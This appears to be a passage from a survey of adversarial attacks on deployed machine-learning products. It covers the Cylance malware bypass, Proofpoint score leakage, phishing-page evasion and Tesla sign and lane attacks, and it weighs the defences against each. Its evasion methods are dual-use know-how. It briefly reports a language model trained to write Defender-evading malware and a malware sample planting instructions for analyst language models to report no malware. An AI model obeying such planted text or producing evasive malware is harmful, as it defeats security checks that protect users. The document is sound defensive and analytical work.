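Skylight's researchers began with no inside knowledge of Cylance's model. They switched on detailed logging, which recorded the product's score for every file it evaluated. The code was obfuscated, but they could still follow its structure, and they learned more from patents and public talks. The model shipped with the product as an encrypted file. Encryption offers limited protection here because any computer that runs the model must be able to decrypt it.

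The researchers soon found that they could call the product's scoring code from a small program they wrote, which let them test as many files as they liked on their own computer. Someone attacking Cloud Vision, by comparison, pays for each query and sends it to a company that can watch for suspicious patterns.

By the end, the researchers had something close to white-box access. They could run the model, read its matrices and trace how each property of a file affected the features. But the table of text strings held only hashes, which are numbers computed from the strings by a process that is hard to reverse, so they could see that certain strings had a large influence but not what those strings were.

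Any vendor who ships a model to customers gives attackers a similar opportunity. In 2021, Sun and colleagues studied mobile apps that contain models and reported that 41% left them unprotected. A vendor can instead keep the model on its own servers. Microsoft, which runs many of its Defender antivirus models this way, argues that attackers must then either skip testing or test where the company can observe them. Attackers can still evade a model kept on a server, as the Cloud Vision attacks show, but they can't test against it for free and in private.

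### An allowance for trusted programs

Cylance's exceptions for trusted programs helped the researchers find a bypass. After the network had scored a file, a second mechanism compared the file with a few dozen known families of programs and could override the network's verdict if it was similar enough to one of them. Skylight suspected that Cylance had added this mechanism as a quick way to correct mistakes, including false alarms about legitimate software.

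The researchers first considered disguising malware as one of the trusted families, but gave up because the comparison used thousands of features, some of them very hard to change. They then used the list for clues about the main model. If Cylance had needed an exception for a program, it might later have retrained the main model to classify that program correctly, and the model might have learned to treat the program's text as strong evidence that a file was safe.

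To test this, they added text from one trusted program to a slightly modified copy of Mimikatz, a well-known tool for stealing passwords. Its score rose from −852 to 999.

Vice describes the mechanism slightly differently from Skylight. It reports Ashkenazy, Skylight's chief executive, as saying that Cylance had given the trusted programs extra weight, which overrode the usual verdict. In Skylight's own account, the altered files got good scores from the main model, and Skylight used the list of exceptions only to decide where to look for suitable text. Skylight guesses that retraining caused the bias. The result fits that guess, but text from some other popular program might have worked too. Permeh did not dispute the general idea. He told Vice that a model trained on good files learns their attributes, and that Cylance might have "overestimated the goodness" of some of them.

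### How many files got through

The researchers then tried the same text on the ten most common malware programs of May 2019, as listed by the Center for Internet Security, and report that all ten got through. They also downloaded 384 malicious files from online repositories. With the text added, the average score of these files rose from −920 to 630, and about 84% of them passed as harmless. When the researchers added the text several times, the average rose to 750 and the share to 88.54%, or 340 of the 384 files.

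*Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public warning from the CERT Coordination Center, reports that Cylance's internal tests gave a lower success rate of 50%. The two sides may have used different files, and neither set was a random sample of the malware in circulation. The CERT Coordination Center judged that even an unsophisticated attacker could find a working file with little effort at either rate, because the attack did not require rewriting the malware.

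### The vendor's response

Skylight did not contact Cylance before it spoke to Vice, so the company had no time to prepare a fix. Within days, BlackBerry (2019) confirmed the flaw but disputed that the bypass was universal. It said the technique got past only one of the product's anti-malware components, in certain circumstances, and that other components guarded memory and controlled scripts and devices. Skylight had run altered files on virtual machines protected by the product, and no component stopped them. This is good evidence that the other components did not make up for the model's error in those trials, although Skylight does not say how many files it ran.

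BlackBerry added checks to the feature-extraction software to detect tampering before it affected the score, altered the model to detect when some features had become disproportionately influential, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The company fixed its cloud scoring first, and products that had connected to its services since 21 July should have received the patch automatically.

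The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop Skylight's particular text and make similar attacks harder, but thought attackers could almost certainly still fool the model by manipulating its remaining features. It based this judgment mainly on attacks against neural networks in other fields, such as face recognition, and said it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files makes such attacks harder. But the MalConv results were already public, and they support its pessimism. The warning advised customers to add other layers of detection and developers to keep using signatures and rules alongside their models.

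In September, BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) announced that the testing company SE Labs had tried Skylight's technique and some others on the updated product, which detected every altered file. BlackBerry had requested the test, and its announcement does not give the number of samples. That month, Skylight reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition, Cylance SmartAV. Skylight had not been able to check the company edition for itself.

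### Good words in spam

Skylight's technique closely resembled an earlier one, padding spam with ordinary words, which Lowd and Meek described in 2005 as the "good word" attack. According to Fleshman and colleagues, Lowd and Meek did not assume access to the filter, so the spammer had to guess which words would help or find out by sending test messages. Other researchers picked the words most common in legitimate mail. Cylance's list of trusted programs made this guesswork much easier.

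Fleshman and colleagues showed that an attacker with full access to a spam filter can evade it by adding a few words. They trained two filters on public collections of mail from 2006 and 2007, then chose the words with the most negative weights, which counted most strongly against a message being spam. Adding seven of these words to every spam message got them all past the first filter, and four were enough for the second. The same approach worked on a malware classifier that checked for short byte sequences. It missed every malicious file after the researchers added the 41 sequences it treated as most harmless.

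Lowd and Meek thought the only effective answer was to retrain the filter periodically. Retraining stops the current words from working, but other words will work against the new model.

### A classifier that padding cannot help

A different remedy is to build a classifier in which no feature ever counts as evidence of innocence. Suppose every feature is a number that the attacker can easily increase but not decrease. A classifier $f$ is monotone if

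$$x \leq x' \quad \text{implies} \quad f(x) \leq f(x'),$$

where $x \leq x'$ means that no feature is smaller in $x'$ than in $x$, and a higher $f$ means that the file is more suspicious. Adding things to a file can then leave its score unchanged or raise it, but never lower it.

A linear model is monotone if none of its weights are negative. For example, a classifier might flag any file that scores at least 4. It adds 3 points if the program interferes with other running programs, 2 if it hides its contents and 1 if it changes the startup settings. It subtracts 1 point for each of three features that are common in legitimate software. The monotone version replaces these three negative weights with zero.

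| File | Suspicious features | Harmless features | Ordinary score | Monotone score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware as written | 3 + 2 + 1 | None | 6 | 6 |
| The same malware, padded | 3 + 2 + 1 | All three | 3 | 6 |
| Legitimate system tool | 3 + 2 | All three | 2 | 5 |

The padded malware gets past the ordinary classifier but not the monotone one. However, the monotone classifier raises a false alarm on the system tool in the last row, which the ordinary classifier clears because of the tool's harmless features. If the vendor raises the threshold to 5.5 to prevent this, the monotone classifier will miss any malware that scores 5.

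Incer and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the classifier and all its parameters and can make any number of the changes they consider easy. If the classifier detects the original file, no combination of those changes will hide it. Because this protection does not depend on secrecy, the method is attractive for a model that ships with a product. The attacker can still remove suspicious features, but that means rewriting part of the malware or finding a tool to disguise it.

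### What it costs in accuracy

Fleshman and colleagues made several detectors non-negative and measured how well they worked when not under attack. Incer and colleagues trained on scans from VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus engines, and compared detection rates at a false alarm rate of about 1%.

| Detector | Measure | Ordinary | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | Accuracy | 94.1% | 89.4% |
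| Byte sequences | Accuracy | 95.5% | 91.1% |
| Spam filter, 2006 mail | Accuracy | 96.5% | 82.6% |
| Spam filter, 2007 mail | Accuracy | 99.7% | 93.6% |
| Incer and colleagues' malware classifier | Malware detected | 74.6% | 61.9% |

For the malware detectors of Fleshman and colleagues, the loss came mostly from missed malware rather than false alarms. MalConv, for instance, caught 97.2% of malicious files, while its constrained version caught 88.8%. The drop of about 13 points in the last row reflects both the constraint and a smaller feature set. Incer and colleagues removed the features that an attacker can easily change in both directions, which left only about half of the original 200,000.

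In return, the non-negative weights cut the attack's success rate against MalConv from 95.4% of files to 0.6%, and stopped the attacks on the other three detectors that Fleshman and colleagues tested. The researchers traced the remaining 0.6% to a quirk in how MalConv pads short files. *Mal2GCN* (2021), a later paper on malware detection, identified a more basic problem. MalConv first converts each byte into a set of learned numbers, so the network cannot be monotone even if all its weights are non-negative. The test results therefore did not guarantee that the evasion rate would stay low.

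The monotone constraint also needs suitable features. Many detectors use proportions, such as the share of a file's text that looks suspicious. If 200 of 1,000 strings are suspicious, the share is 20%, but an attacker can halve it by adding 1,000 harmless strings. Gimenez and colleagues tested this with EMBER, a standard set of malware features that includes such proportions. They ran eight automated attacks on 200 malicious files for each model. An ordinary neural network resisted every attack for 82.0% of the files. A monotone network did so for only 71.5%, and the constraint also reduced detection.

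Gimenez and colleagues then hand-picked 40 features that an attacker without the malware's source code would find hard to reduce. With these features, no attack got past the monotone network, but it became much worse at detecting malware. The researchers measured detection by the chance that a model scores a random malicious file as more suspicious than a random harmless one, which is 50% for guessing. The monotone network reached 69.0%, and an ordinary network with the same features reached 89.9%. The ordinary network also resisted every attack in the test, though it had no guarantee against other attacks. Much of the benefit in these tests therefore came from choosing better features.

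Choosing the features may not require an expert. Gimenez and colleagues used 1,033 attacked files to automatically drop every feature that an attack had reduced. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then resisted all the attacks and still scored 95.2% on detection, compared with 96.2% when it used every feature. Adversarial training on the same files gave better detection, at up to 97.6%, but about 5% of the attacks succeeded. Both methods learn from known attacks, so a new kind of change to a file could defeat them. The guarantee of a monotone model holds only if the list of easy changes is complete.

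A vendor can also run both kinds of model. Incer and colleagues flagged a file if either an ordinary or a monotone classifier labeled it malicious. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the pair detected 73% of malware, almost as much as the ordinary classifier alone. Padding could not hide the 56% of malware that the monotone classifier detected, but the 17% that only the ordinary classifier detected remained open to evasion.

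Monotone models still become less accurate over time. Incer and colleagues trained one on scans up to March 2013. It detected 57% of the malware in the next batch of scans but only 44% in June 2014, when it also raised more than four times as many false alarms. The ordinary classifier's detection rate also fell, from 68% to 47%. These declines cast doubt on a selling point that Skylight attributes to AI vendors, that a model can last for years without updates.

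### Attacks on Microsoft Defender

Microsoft put its first monotone models into Defender's cloud service in late 2018, after reading the paper by Incer and colleagues. By 2019 it had three, which run alongside the ordinary models. Microsoft says that they detect less malware overall but catch some files that the ordinary models miss, and that on an average of 200,000 devices a month, one of them blocks malware that no other model would have stopped. This is Microsoft's own count, and the company does not say how many false alarms the model raises.

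Microsoft's experience also shows how hard it is to decide what an attacker can add to a program. Incer and colleagues assumed that malware authors could not get a trusted company's digital signature, so they let their classifier treat a missing signature as suspicious. They accepted only signers with at least 100 harmless programs and no malicious ones in their data. Microsoft reports that attackers impersonate legitimate businesses to obtain trusted certificates, and that LockerGoga, a ransomware program used against industrial companies in 2019, carried a valid signature. Microsoft's monotone models ignore certificates.

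Microsoft says these models are "key to preventing" attacks like the one on Cylance. The mathematics supports this claim for attacks that pad files, but Microsoft gives no results from tests on Skylight's files.

Attackers have also tried to influence what Defender's models learn. *Protecting the Protector* (Parikh, 2018), a talk at the Black Hat security conference, described a 2017 episode in which attackers guessed the main features of a model and sent fake traffic to match. Microsoft added models that used other features, and together the models filtered the fake traffic out of the training data. The attack was closer to poisoning than to evasion, and a monotone constraint would not have prevented it.

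Language models could make it cheaper to write new malware instead of padding old files. In 2025, Kyle Avery of the security company Outflank trained one to produce malware that gets past Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, the business version of Defender. It succeeded about 8% of the time, according to Mott's *AI malware can now evade Microsoft Defender*. Avery said that a model from Anthropic succeeded less than 1% of the time and one from DeepSeek less than 0.5%. Windows Central's *AI powered malware eludes Microsoft Defender's security checks* reports that the work took about three months and the training cost $1,500 to $1,600.

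A success rate of 8% means about one working file in 12 attempts, which takes little effort if the attacker can test files privately and discard the failures. If each attempt has to run against Microsoft's cloud, the failures may alert the company. The figures are Avery's own and predate his presentation of the work. They cover the whole product, so they do not show how well the monotone classifiers alone resisted the attack. A monotone classifier would not guarantee detection here anyway, because a newly written program may not contain the suspicious features of an older one.

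Some malware authors have begun to target the language models that analysts use to examine suspicious files. In June 2025, the security company Check Point described a sample that contained instructions for such a model to report finding no malware. The attempt failed on the models Check Point tried.

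## Spam and phishing filters: Proofpoint, Facebook and a commercial phishing detector

Cylance's model ran on customers' own computers, where Skylight could test files in private. A mail filter usually runs on a server between the sender and the recipient, and the sender seldom learns how it rated a message. Email Protection, which the security company Proofpoint sells to businesses, was an exception because it wrote its scores into the messages it handled, and outsiders could obtain those scores.

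Two security researchers, Pearce and Landers, used these scores to train a surrogate model and find wording that the real filter rated as safe. *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (Pearce and Landers, 2019) describes their published code as a way of "stealing scored datasets" and creating "a copy-cat model for abuse". They presented the work on 7 September 2019 at DerbyCon, a security conference, in a talk that dealt more broadly with how attackers can use machine learning (*42*, DerbyCon, 2019). In March 2020, NIST published the weakness as CVE-2019-20634 in a public list of software flaws.

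### Scores that came back with a bounce

Mail servers can add lines called headers to a message, and most mail programs hide them from the reader. Email Protection added a header with details of its spam scoring. Customers mainly used this header to see the results in other software that handled the message later.

The sender wouldn't normally see this header, because it was on the recipient's copy, but could get it by writing to an address that didn't exist. Unless the customer had set Email Protection to check addresses first, it scored the message, added the header and passed the message to the customer's mail server. That server couldn't find the mailbox, so it sent back a notice of failed delivery, called a bounce, with the header in it. The sender then had the score, and no employee had seen the message. As in the attack on Cloud Vision, the sender could use the scores to tell whether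 a change to the message had helped, even if the verdict stayed the same.

### From scores to wording

MITRE, a US research organisation that keeps a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes how Pearce and Landers carried out the attack. They sent many messages through the product and collected the scores from the headers. Each message had several scores, so they examined the correlations between them to find the one that best reflected the filter's overall safety rating. This score generally ranged from 1 to 999, with higher values for safer messages.

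They then trained a neural network to predict the score from the words in a message, ignoring their order. A simpler, linear surrogate is enough to show how such copying works. It predicts the score as

$$\hat s = b + w_1n_1 + w_2n_2 + \dots,$$

where $n_1$ is the number of times the first word occurs, $w_1$ is that word's effect on the score, and $b$ is the score of a message with none of the listed words. Suppose a message with only the first word scores 560, one with only the second scores 420, and one with both scores 480. These results fit $b = 500$, $w_1 = 60$ and $w_2 = -80$. The attacker can now predict that a message with the first word twice and without the second will score 620, and doesn't have to send it to find out. Real messages contain thousands of different words, so the attacker needs many more scores, and a neural network can also learn that some words matter only in combination.

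With the surrogate on their own computer, Pearce and Landers could search for the most influential words without sending any more mail. They used what they found to write malicious messages that the real filter scored favourably. This is a "good word" attack like those in the previous section, but the surrogate removes most of the guesswork.

### What a better score was worth

MITRE concludes that the researchers bypassed the filter. The official description in NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* says only that an attacker can write emails that receive better scores, "with a goal of delivering malicious emails". It does not say how many would be delivered.

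Proofpoint objected in its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) that the copied score was an interim result, which the product did not use directly to block spam. Raising that score may help a message get through, but other parts of the filter can still reject it. MITRE's account of the attack gives no delivery rate, so the evidence for the leak and the copying is much stronger than the evidence for a complete bypass.

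Proofpoint also says that it updates its spam rules every five minutes and that the "vast majority" of customers use a second, newer engine as well. That engine updates its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient, so scores collected through one address should reveal little about how it will treat mail to another. This defence is plausible, but the company gives no test results for it. The frequent rule updates are less reassuring, because they may not change how the older model weighs words, and Proofpoint does not say how often it retrained that model.

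The company rated the flaw 3.7 out of 10, or "low". It treated the flaw as an information leak, counting a minor loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity. NIST's taxonomy classifies evasion as an integrity violation, so a rating that assumed successful evasion would have been higher.

Proofpoint recommended that customers turn on recipient verification, which rejects mail to nonexistent addresses before it can cause a bounce. Customers could also choose to stop adding the header. Removing the header should be the more thorough remedy, since an attacker with access to a mailbox at any customer could otherwise still read the scores there. The company says this does not make the filter less effective. Neither change alters the model, so wording an attacker has already found may continue to work until Proofpoint retrains the model.

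### Facebook's four layers

A spammer on Facebook starts with much less information. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's owner, Meta, describe how the site deals with someone who tries to post a pornographic image with text that tempts people to click a link. Facebook's model for judging content is the last of four layers of defence.

| Layer | What Facebook tries to find out | What it looks for |
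|---|---|---|
| Automation | Whether a program is performing the action | Scripts, bots and emulated devices |
| Access | Whether the sender obtained permission to post legitimately | Fake or hijacked accounts and stolen access tokens, which let software act for an account |
| Activity | Whether the account behaves like an ordinary user's | Unusual speed, mix of actions or contact with other users |
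| Application | Whether the content itself breaks the rules | Nudity, hate speech or gun sales, for example |

Most research on evading such a system assumes that a single classifier examines the content and immediately returns its verdict to the attacker, who can send as many test pictures as the method requires. Facebook's automation layer is meant to stop this kind of repeated querying. Posting also requires an account, so an attacker who loses accounts during testing has to keep finding new ones.

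The activity layer detects spammers by how their accounts behave. A reviewer of the paper objected that a spammer who uploads one picture behaves just like millions of ordinary users. Apruzzese and colleagues agreed, but replied that few people buy from any one spam post, so professional spammers have to post a lot to make money. They usually automate the work, which makes their accounts behave differently from ordinary ones. A spammer who posts slowly and carefully imitates a normal user may get past the activity layer, but this takes a lot of work for little return. Facebook can tolerate missing a few such spammers, and the application layer may still catch their pictures.

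That argument is weaker for fraud against a single valuable target, where one successful message may bring in enough money to justify weeks of preparation. The paper also gives no detection rates for any layer, so it explains why an attack is difficult but not how often one succeeds.

### Why a blocked sender can't tell which layer acted

If Facebook blocks the post, the spammer doesn't know whether to change the picture, slow down, get a better account or stop using a script. Each layer can contain several models as well as hand-written rules, and the layers share information. For example, if the access layer flags an account as possibly fake, but with too little confidence to block it, the activity layer may allow that account fewer posts than usual. The spammer then hits a posting limit that was lowered because of the account.

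A separate response layer decides what to do about content judged malicious. It can ban the account, remove the post, show a CAPTCHA (a test meant to tell people from programs) or take no immediate action. The same post may therefore get different responses at different times, and a spammer whose post stays up can't be sure that Facebook considers it harmless.

This makes it hard to train a surrogate on Facebook's reactions. Suppose a spammer posts 100 different pictures, and the content model would reject 20 of them. The access layer flags some of the accounts as suspicious and blocks 60 posts regardless of what they show, including 12 of those 20 pictures. The content model then rejects the other 8. The spammer sees 68 blocked posts, but the content model would have accepted the picture in 48 of them. A surrogate trained on these results would mostly learn to avoid pictures that the content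 model would accept.

Another of the paper's reviewers warned against defences that work only because attackers don't know about them. Facebook's system benefits somewhat from secrecy, but a spammer who knew about all four layers would still have to find convincing accounts and post slowly enough to look normal, which would both add to the cost of spamming.

### A month of doubtful phishing pages

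Phishers copy the login page of a bank or another well-known company to steal passwords. Apruzzese and colleagues examined the logs of a commercial phishing detector to see how phishers try to evade it. The detector runs several image classifiers on a picture of each page, for tasks such as identifying logos, comparing the page with genuine ones and finding login forms. Their combined output is a score for how likely the page is to be phishing. When the result is uncertain, human analysts review the page, and their answers help to improve the system.

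Phishers get little feedback from the commercial phishing detector. They would have to subscribe to the company's product, visit their own page and wait to see whether the company added it to a blocklist.

The researchers limited the study to pages that imitated the 40 websites phishers targeted most in July 2022. The detector analysed hundreds of thousands of inputs that month and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers inspected about 4,600 of these by eye, stopping when they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The detector was uncertain about the pages they discarded for other reasons, such as a new logo missing from its training data.

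They then recorded the tricks on each of the 100 pages.

| Trick | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in an altered style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several forms or a grid of images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised login wording | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages combined tricks. For example, six had neither a logo nor a company name. Blurring, cropping, stretching and masking interfere with optical character recognition, software that reads text in pictures. Phishers have used such methods for decades. None of the tricks in the table requires computing a gradient, and a phisher can do most of them with ordinary image-editing software.

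The study is good evidence that phishers try to evade image classifiers and that simple changes can make a commercial detector uncertain. It does not show how often phishers succeed, because pages the detector is uncertain about go to an analyst, who may still recognise them as phishing.

The study also cannot prove that no phisher used gradients. A phisher might choose a blur by guessing or by computing its effect on a surrogate model, and the resulting page could look the same. Apruzzese and colleagues say that only asking the attacker would settle the question completely, but they think the use of gradients is unlikely because methods that take little effort already work.

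Another problem is that the researchers looked only at pages about which the detector was uncertain. A successful gradient attack should make the detector confident that a page is harmless, so the page would never have reached the analysts. Biggio and colleagues recommended this kind of attack when they advised attackers to aim well past the threshold. The researchers also judged screenshots by eye, and people can easily miss very small pixel changes. The study is therefore better evidence about common, visible tricks than about rare, sophisticated attacks.

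### Ten pages and seven detectors

A 2021 contest gave attackers much better feedback. The organisers supplied ten phishing pages and seven detectors. Contestants had to change each page's HTML, the code from which a browser builds the page, without changing how the page looked. They could submit any page to the detectors, each of which returned a probability that the page was phishing. A page evaded a detector if this probability fell below 0.1. Each evasion earned one point, so a perfect score was 70. The organisers broke ties by the number of queries each team had made.

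Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors. Apruzzese and colleagues later obtained records of the 42-day contest from its organisers and reconstructed when each team submitted its work.

| Place | Queries | First submission | Last submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 320 | Day 31 | Day 42 |
| Second | 343 | Day 31 | Day 41 |
| Third | 608 | Day 5 | Day 12 |
| Fourth | 9,982 | Day 17 | Day 42 |

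Testing all ten pages once against all seven detectors took 70 queries. The winners used fewer queries than five such tests would need, while the fourth team used enough for about 142. Researchers often measure an attack's efficiency by the number of queries it uses, and by that measure the winners were about 31 times as efficient as the fourth team.

The dates suggest a different ranking. The third-placed contestant worked alone and had finished by day 12. The winning team, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, finished on day 42. If both had worked every day, they would have spent 84 person-days, seven times as many as the third-placed contestant. (The paper puts the ratio at eight, but this doesn't follow from its figures.) Nobody recorded the hours worked, so the 84 person-days are only an upper limit. The fourth team probably automated its attack, which would explain its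 large number of queries, and may have needed little human effort.

Queries can also be very cheap. At Cloud Vision's 2019 price of $1.50 per 1,000, the fourth team's queries would have cost about $15 and the winners' queries about 50 cents. Almost any attacker would pay the extra $14.50 to avoid several weeks of expert work. Queries cost more if the defender detects them and closes accounts, as Facebook does, but the contest had no such penalty.

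The public leaderboard also affected the result. Everyone knew from day 12 that they needed fewer than 608 queries to win, and the winners chose to wait and watch the other teams. They said they had first considered copying the detectors with a surrogate, which takes many queries, but gave this up when they saw that the leader had used only 343. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt this account, because the score of 343 appeared on day 41 and the winners had made their first submission ten days earlier. On day 42, seven hours after the second-placed team's last submission, the winners submitted nine pages that evaded every detector, mainly through a detailed knowledge of HTML.

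The winner of the attack phase of a 2020 malware contest had also relied on knowledge of the file format. In the defence phase, the winning team combined signatures and a learned model with a layer designed to catch attackers who kept querying the detector. This system stopped 77% of the malware that contestants later submitted. But the winner of the attack phase got all 50 of the supplied malware samples past every detector, including this one, by placing each malicious program inside another program.

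### Recognising disguised words in Gmail

Spammers also disguise individual words. Google (2023) lists look-alike letters from other alphabets, invisible characters and added keywords among the methods they use against Gmail and other services. The first two interfere with preprocessing. If the filter looks up each word in a fixed list, the list may contain "watches" but not the misspelling "wacthes". A person still understands the advertisement, but the model can't use what it learned about the correct spelling.

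Google replaced this stage of Gmail's spam classifier with a new text encoder. *RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the encoder, which starts from the characters of a word, so it doesn't need an entry for every possible spelling. A small neural network then turns the word into a list of 256 numbers. The researchers trained this network on pairs of words using metric learning, which teaches a model to give similar numbers to related items and different numbers to unrelated ones. A misspelled word should then get almost the same numbers as the original, so the spam classifier can treat the two alike.

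According to Google, the new encoder raised Gmail's spam detection rate by 38%, reduced false positives by 19.4% and cut the model's use of TPUs, Google's specialised AI processors, by 83%. Making a model robust often reduces its accuracy or increases the computing power it needs, as happened with the monotone malware classifiers, but here Google reports improvements in both. TPU use fell partly because the encoder has only about 200,000 parameters and allowed Google to shrink the model behind it as well.

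The 38% is harder to interpret, because Google does not publish the detection rate before or after the change. If it is a relative increase in the share of spam detected, the old classifier can't have caught more than about 72% of the spam in the test, since a 38% increase from any higher rate would exceed 100%. That would be a poor rate for an entire mail service, so the figure probably describes one classifier or a difficult selection of mail. These are also Google's own measurements of how the model handled the mail it received, and they don't measure how it would handle an attacker who had studied the new encoder.

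Such an attacker can study the encoder, because Google released its code. Although Gmail's spam classifier remains private, anyone can test spellings on the encoder to look for ones that people can read but the encoder places far from the original word. Bursztein and colleagues report that models with RETVec resist character-level attacks significantly better than models with other encoders.

RETVec also protects much less against added keywords. These can be ordinary, correctly spelled words, so encoding them accurately does not stop them from misleading the classifier. RETVec would therefore not have removed the weakness that Pearce and Landers exploited at Proofpoint.

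### Newer filters and a way around them

Proofpoint (2026) has since described how it tests its current detection models, which examine message text, sender details, links and the pages they open. The company compares each new model with the existing one on labelled data. It then runs the new model on live mail without letting it affect delivery, and deploys it only if it performs better. Analysts check the model's mistakes, and the company uses their corrections in later training.

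These tests can show that a new model handles current mail better than the old one, but not how attackers will respond to it, because senders have had no chance to adapt to a model that doesn't yet affect their messages. To test that, someone would have to attack the new model before its release. Proofpoint keeps its training methods secret and may run such tests, but it doesn't mention them in the document.

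Criminals can also exploit a filter's protective features. Proofpoint rewrites links in customers' mail so that clicks go first to its scanning service, which can block sites already identified as malicious. Cloudflare, which sells a competing email security service, reports in *Attackers abusing Proofpoint & Intermedia link wrapping to deliver phishing payloads* (2025) that criminals used these rewritten links to hide phishing sites in June and July 2025. Recipients may trust a link that starts with a security company's address, and the scanner lets the click through if the site hasn't been identified yet. A better encoder would not have stopped the criminals, because they didn't need to mislead a text classifier with altered wording.

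## Driver assistance: altered road signs, lane markings and projections

An attacker has less control over what reaches a car's model than a spammer, who chooses exactly which characters reach a mail filter. The car's own camera takes the pictures, so the attacker can only change objects in the world, for example by putting tape on a road sign, stickers on the road or a projected image on either. The camera then records the object at a shrinking distance and a changing angle as the car approaches, in whatever light there is.

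This section covers driver-assistance systems, which leave a human driver in charge. Their learned models find lane lines, traffic signs and obstacles in camera images. Depending on the car, the software may then show the speed limit on the dashboard, steer within the lane or change the car's speed.

### A pattern that works from many views

An adversarial example computed for one grid of pixels often stops working when the viewpoint changes slightly, which suggested that real systems might not be at risk. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) showed how to make examples that keep working after such changes. Three of the researchers also worked on the Cloud Vision attack.

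Their method, expectation over transformation, includes the changes of view in the calculation. Let $x$ be the original pattern, $x'$ the altered one and $t$ the label the attacker wants. Let $\tau$ stand for everything that happens between the printed pattern and the picture the model receives, such as a rotation, a change of brightness or camera noise. The attacker chooses a range $T$ of such transformations and looks for the pattern that maximises

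$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim T}\big[\log P(t \mid \tau(x'))\big]\;-\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim T}\big[d(\tau(x'),\tau(x))\big].$$

The first term is the average log-probability of the attacker's target label over all the transformations. Its negative is the attacker's average loss. The second term is the average difference between the altered and original objects in the camera image, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this difference.

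Suppose one pattern gets the label the attacker wants with a probability of 99% from the front, but only 1% from the side and 1% in shade. A second pattern gets 70%, 60% and 65% in the same conditions. An ordinary attack that optimizes only for the front view would produce the first pattern. The new objective averages the logarithm of the probability over all three views, which gives −3.07 for the first pattern and −0.43 for the second, so the second scores much higher.

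Nobody can compute the average over every possible view, so the attack uses a random sample of views at each step. For three-dimensional objects, Athalye and colleagues used 40 views per step. They traced the gradient from each view back to the colours on the object's surface and averaged the results. Averaging mostly cancels colour changes that help the attack from one angle but hurt it from others, so the changes that accumulate over the steps are those that help from nearly every angle.

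They tested this on Inception V3, to which they had white-box access. The model gave flat images the chosen wrong label in 96.4% of random simulated views. The researchers then 3D-printed a turtle designed to be classified as a rifle and photographed it from many sides. The model labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and a turtle in two. For a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso, the attack worked in 59 of 100 photographs.

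A wider range of views generally requires a more visible change to the object, and the change isn't guaranteed to work for views outside the chosen range. But the range doesn't have to be modelled very accurately, since a crude model of lighting and printing errors was enough for the turtle.

Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues were working on road signs at about the same time, and the 2018 published version of their paper is usually cited for stickers on stop signs. Their method optimised a pattern over a fixed set of photographs taken by hand, which, according to Athalye and colleagues, takes more preparation and does not obviously extend to three-dimensional objects. These early experiments used research models, so they did not show whether a pattern would also mislead a car that somebody could buy.

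### Stickers that a Tesla took for a lane line

*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), from the Chinese technology company Tencent's Keen Security Lab, describes tests on a Tesla Model S 75 with Autopilot hardware version 2.5 and software version 2018.6.1. The researchers had broken into the car's Autopilot computer, so they could feed it altered pictures and read the network's output while they developed the attack. The finished attack needed only stickers on the road.

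They first tried to hide a lane line. On a real road, this required patches so conspicuous that they expected a driver to notice them, and they concluded that the lane recognition was hard to disable. They suspected that Tesla had trained it on many broken or partly covered lines.

A network trained this way to recognise a worn line from a few traces may also accept traces that never belonged to a line. The researchers put small stickers on the road at an intersection, and the self-steering car treated them as the continuation of its lane and drove into the lane for oncoming traffic. The report gives no success rate. It notes that the car relied entirely on the camera for this decision, and that a check for lanes leading into oncoming traffic could have prevented the error.

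In a reply published by Tencent Keen Security Lab, Tesla called the result "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override Autopilot with the steering wheel or brakes and should always be ready to do so. Tesla gave a similar answer about another test, in which a picture on a television in front of the windscreen switched on the automatic wipers. It did not dispute in either reply that the models made the mistakes.

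### A 35 mph sign read as 85

The security company McAfee spent 18 months researching attacks on sign recognition. Its researchers built their own classifier around a webcam and designed stickers that made it misread speed-limit signs. They tried the stickers on a 2016 Tesla Model S and a 2016 Model X. Both cars had Tesla's first hardware pack, which used a camera system and EyeQ3 chip from the supplier Mobileye.

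The transfer attack worked almost immediately. McAfee's own classifier had been hard to mislead, and stickers in random places had not affected it, so the researchers expected to need several carefully placed stickers to fool the cars too. But as they removed stickers, the camera kept misreading the sign. A single short piece of black tape was enough to make it read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph. Many people who saw the sign did not notice the alteration.

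The mistake could also affect the car's speed. When the driver double-tapped a lever to switch on cruise control, the car set its cruising speed to the limit it had read. In McAfee's test, it began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the tester braked well before it reached that speed. The attack depended on the driver using this feature while the car was still relying on the misread limit, and not reacting to the wrong number on the display.

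McAfee informed Tesla and Mobileye more than 90 days before publication. Both companies thanked the researchers but announced no plans to fix existing cars. Mobileye said that newer versions of its camera handled such cases, and a very limited test on a 2020 vehicle was consistent with this. Tesla did not answer questions from Fortune (2020), which reported that Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's systems in 2016.

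McAfee described its work as "highly academic at this time". *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had already reported that specially printed signs consistently misled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving.

### Projected people and signs

A projector can add an image to the road without leaving a physical trace. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (advanced driver-assistance system), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tested two products with such "phantoms", images that have no depth but look like real objects on camera.

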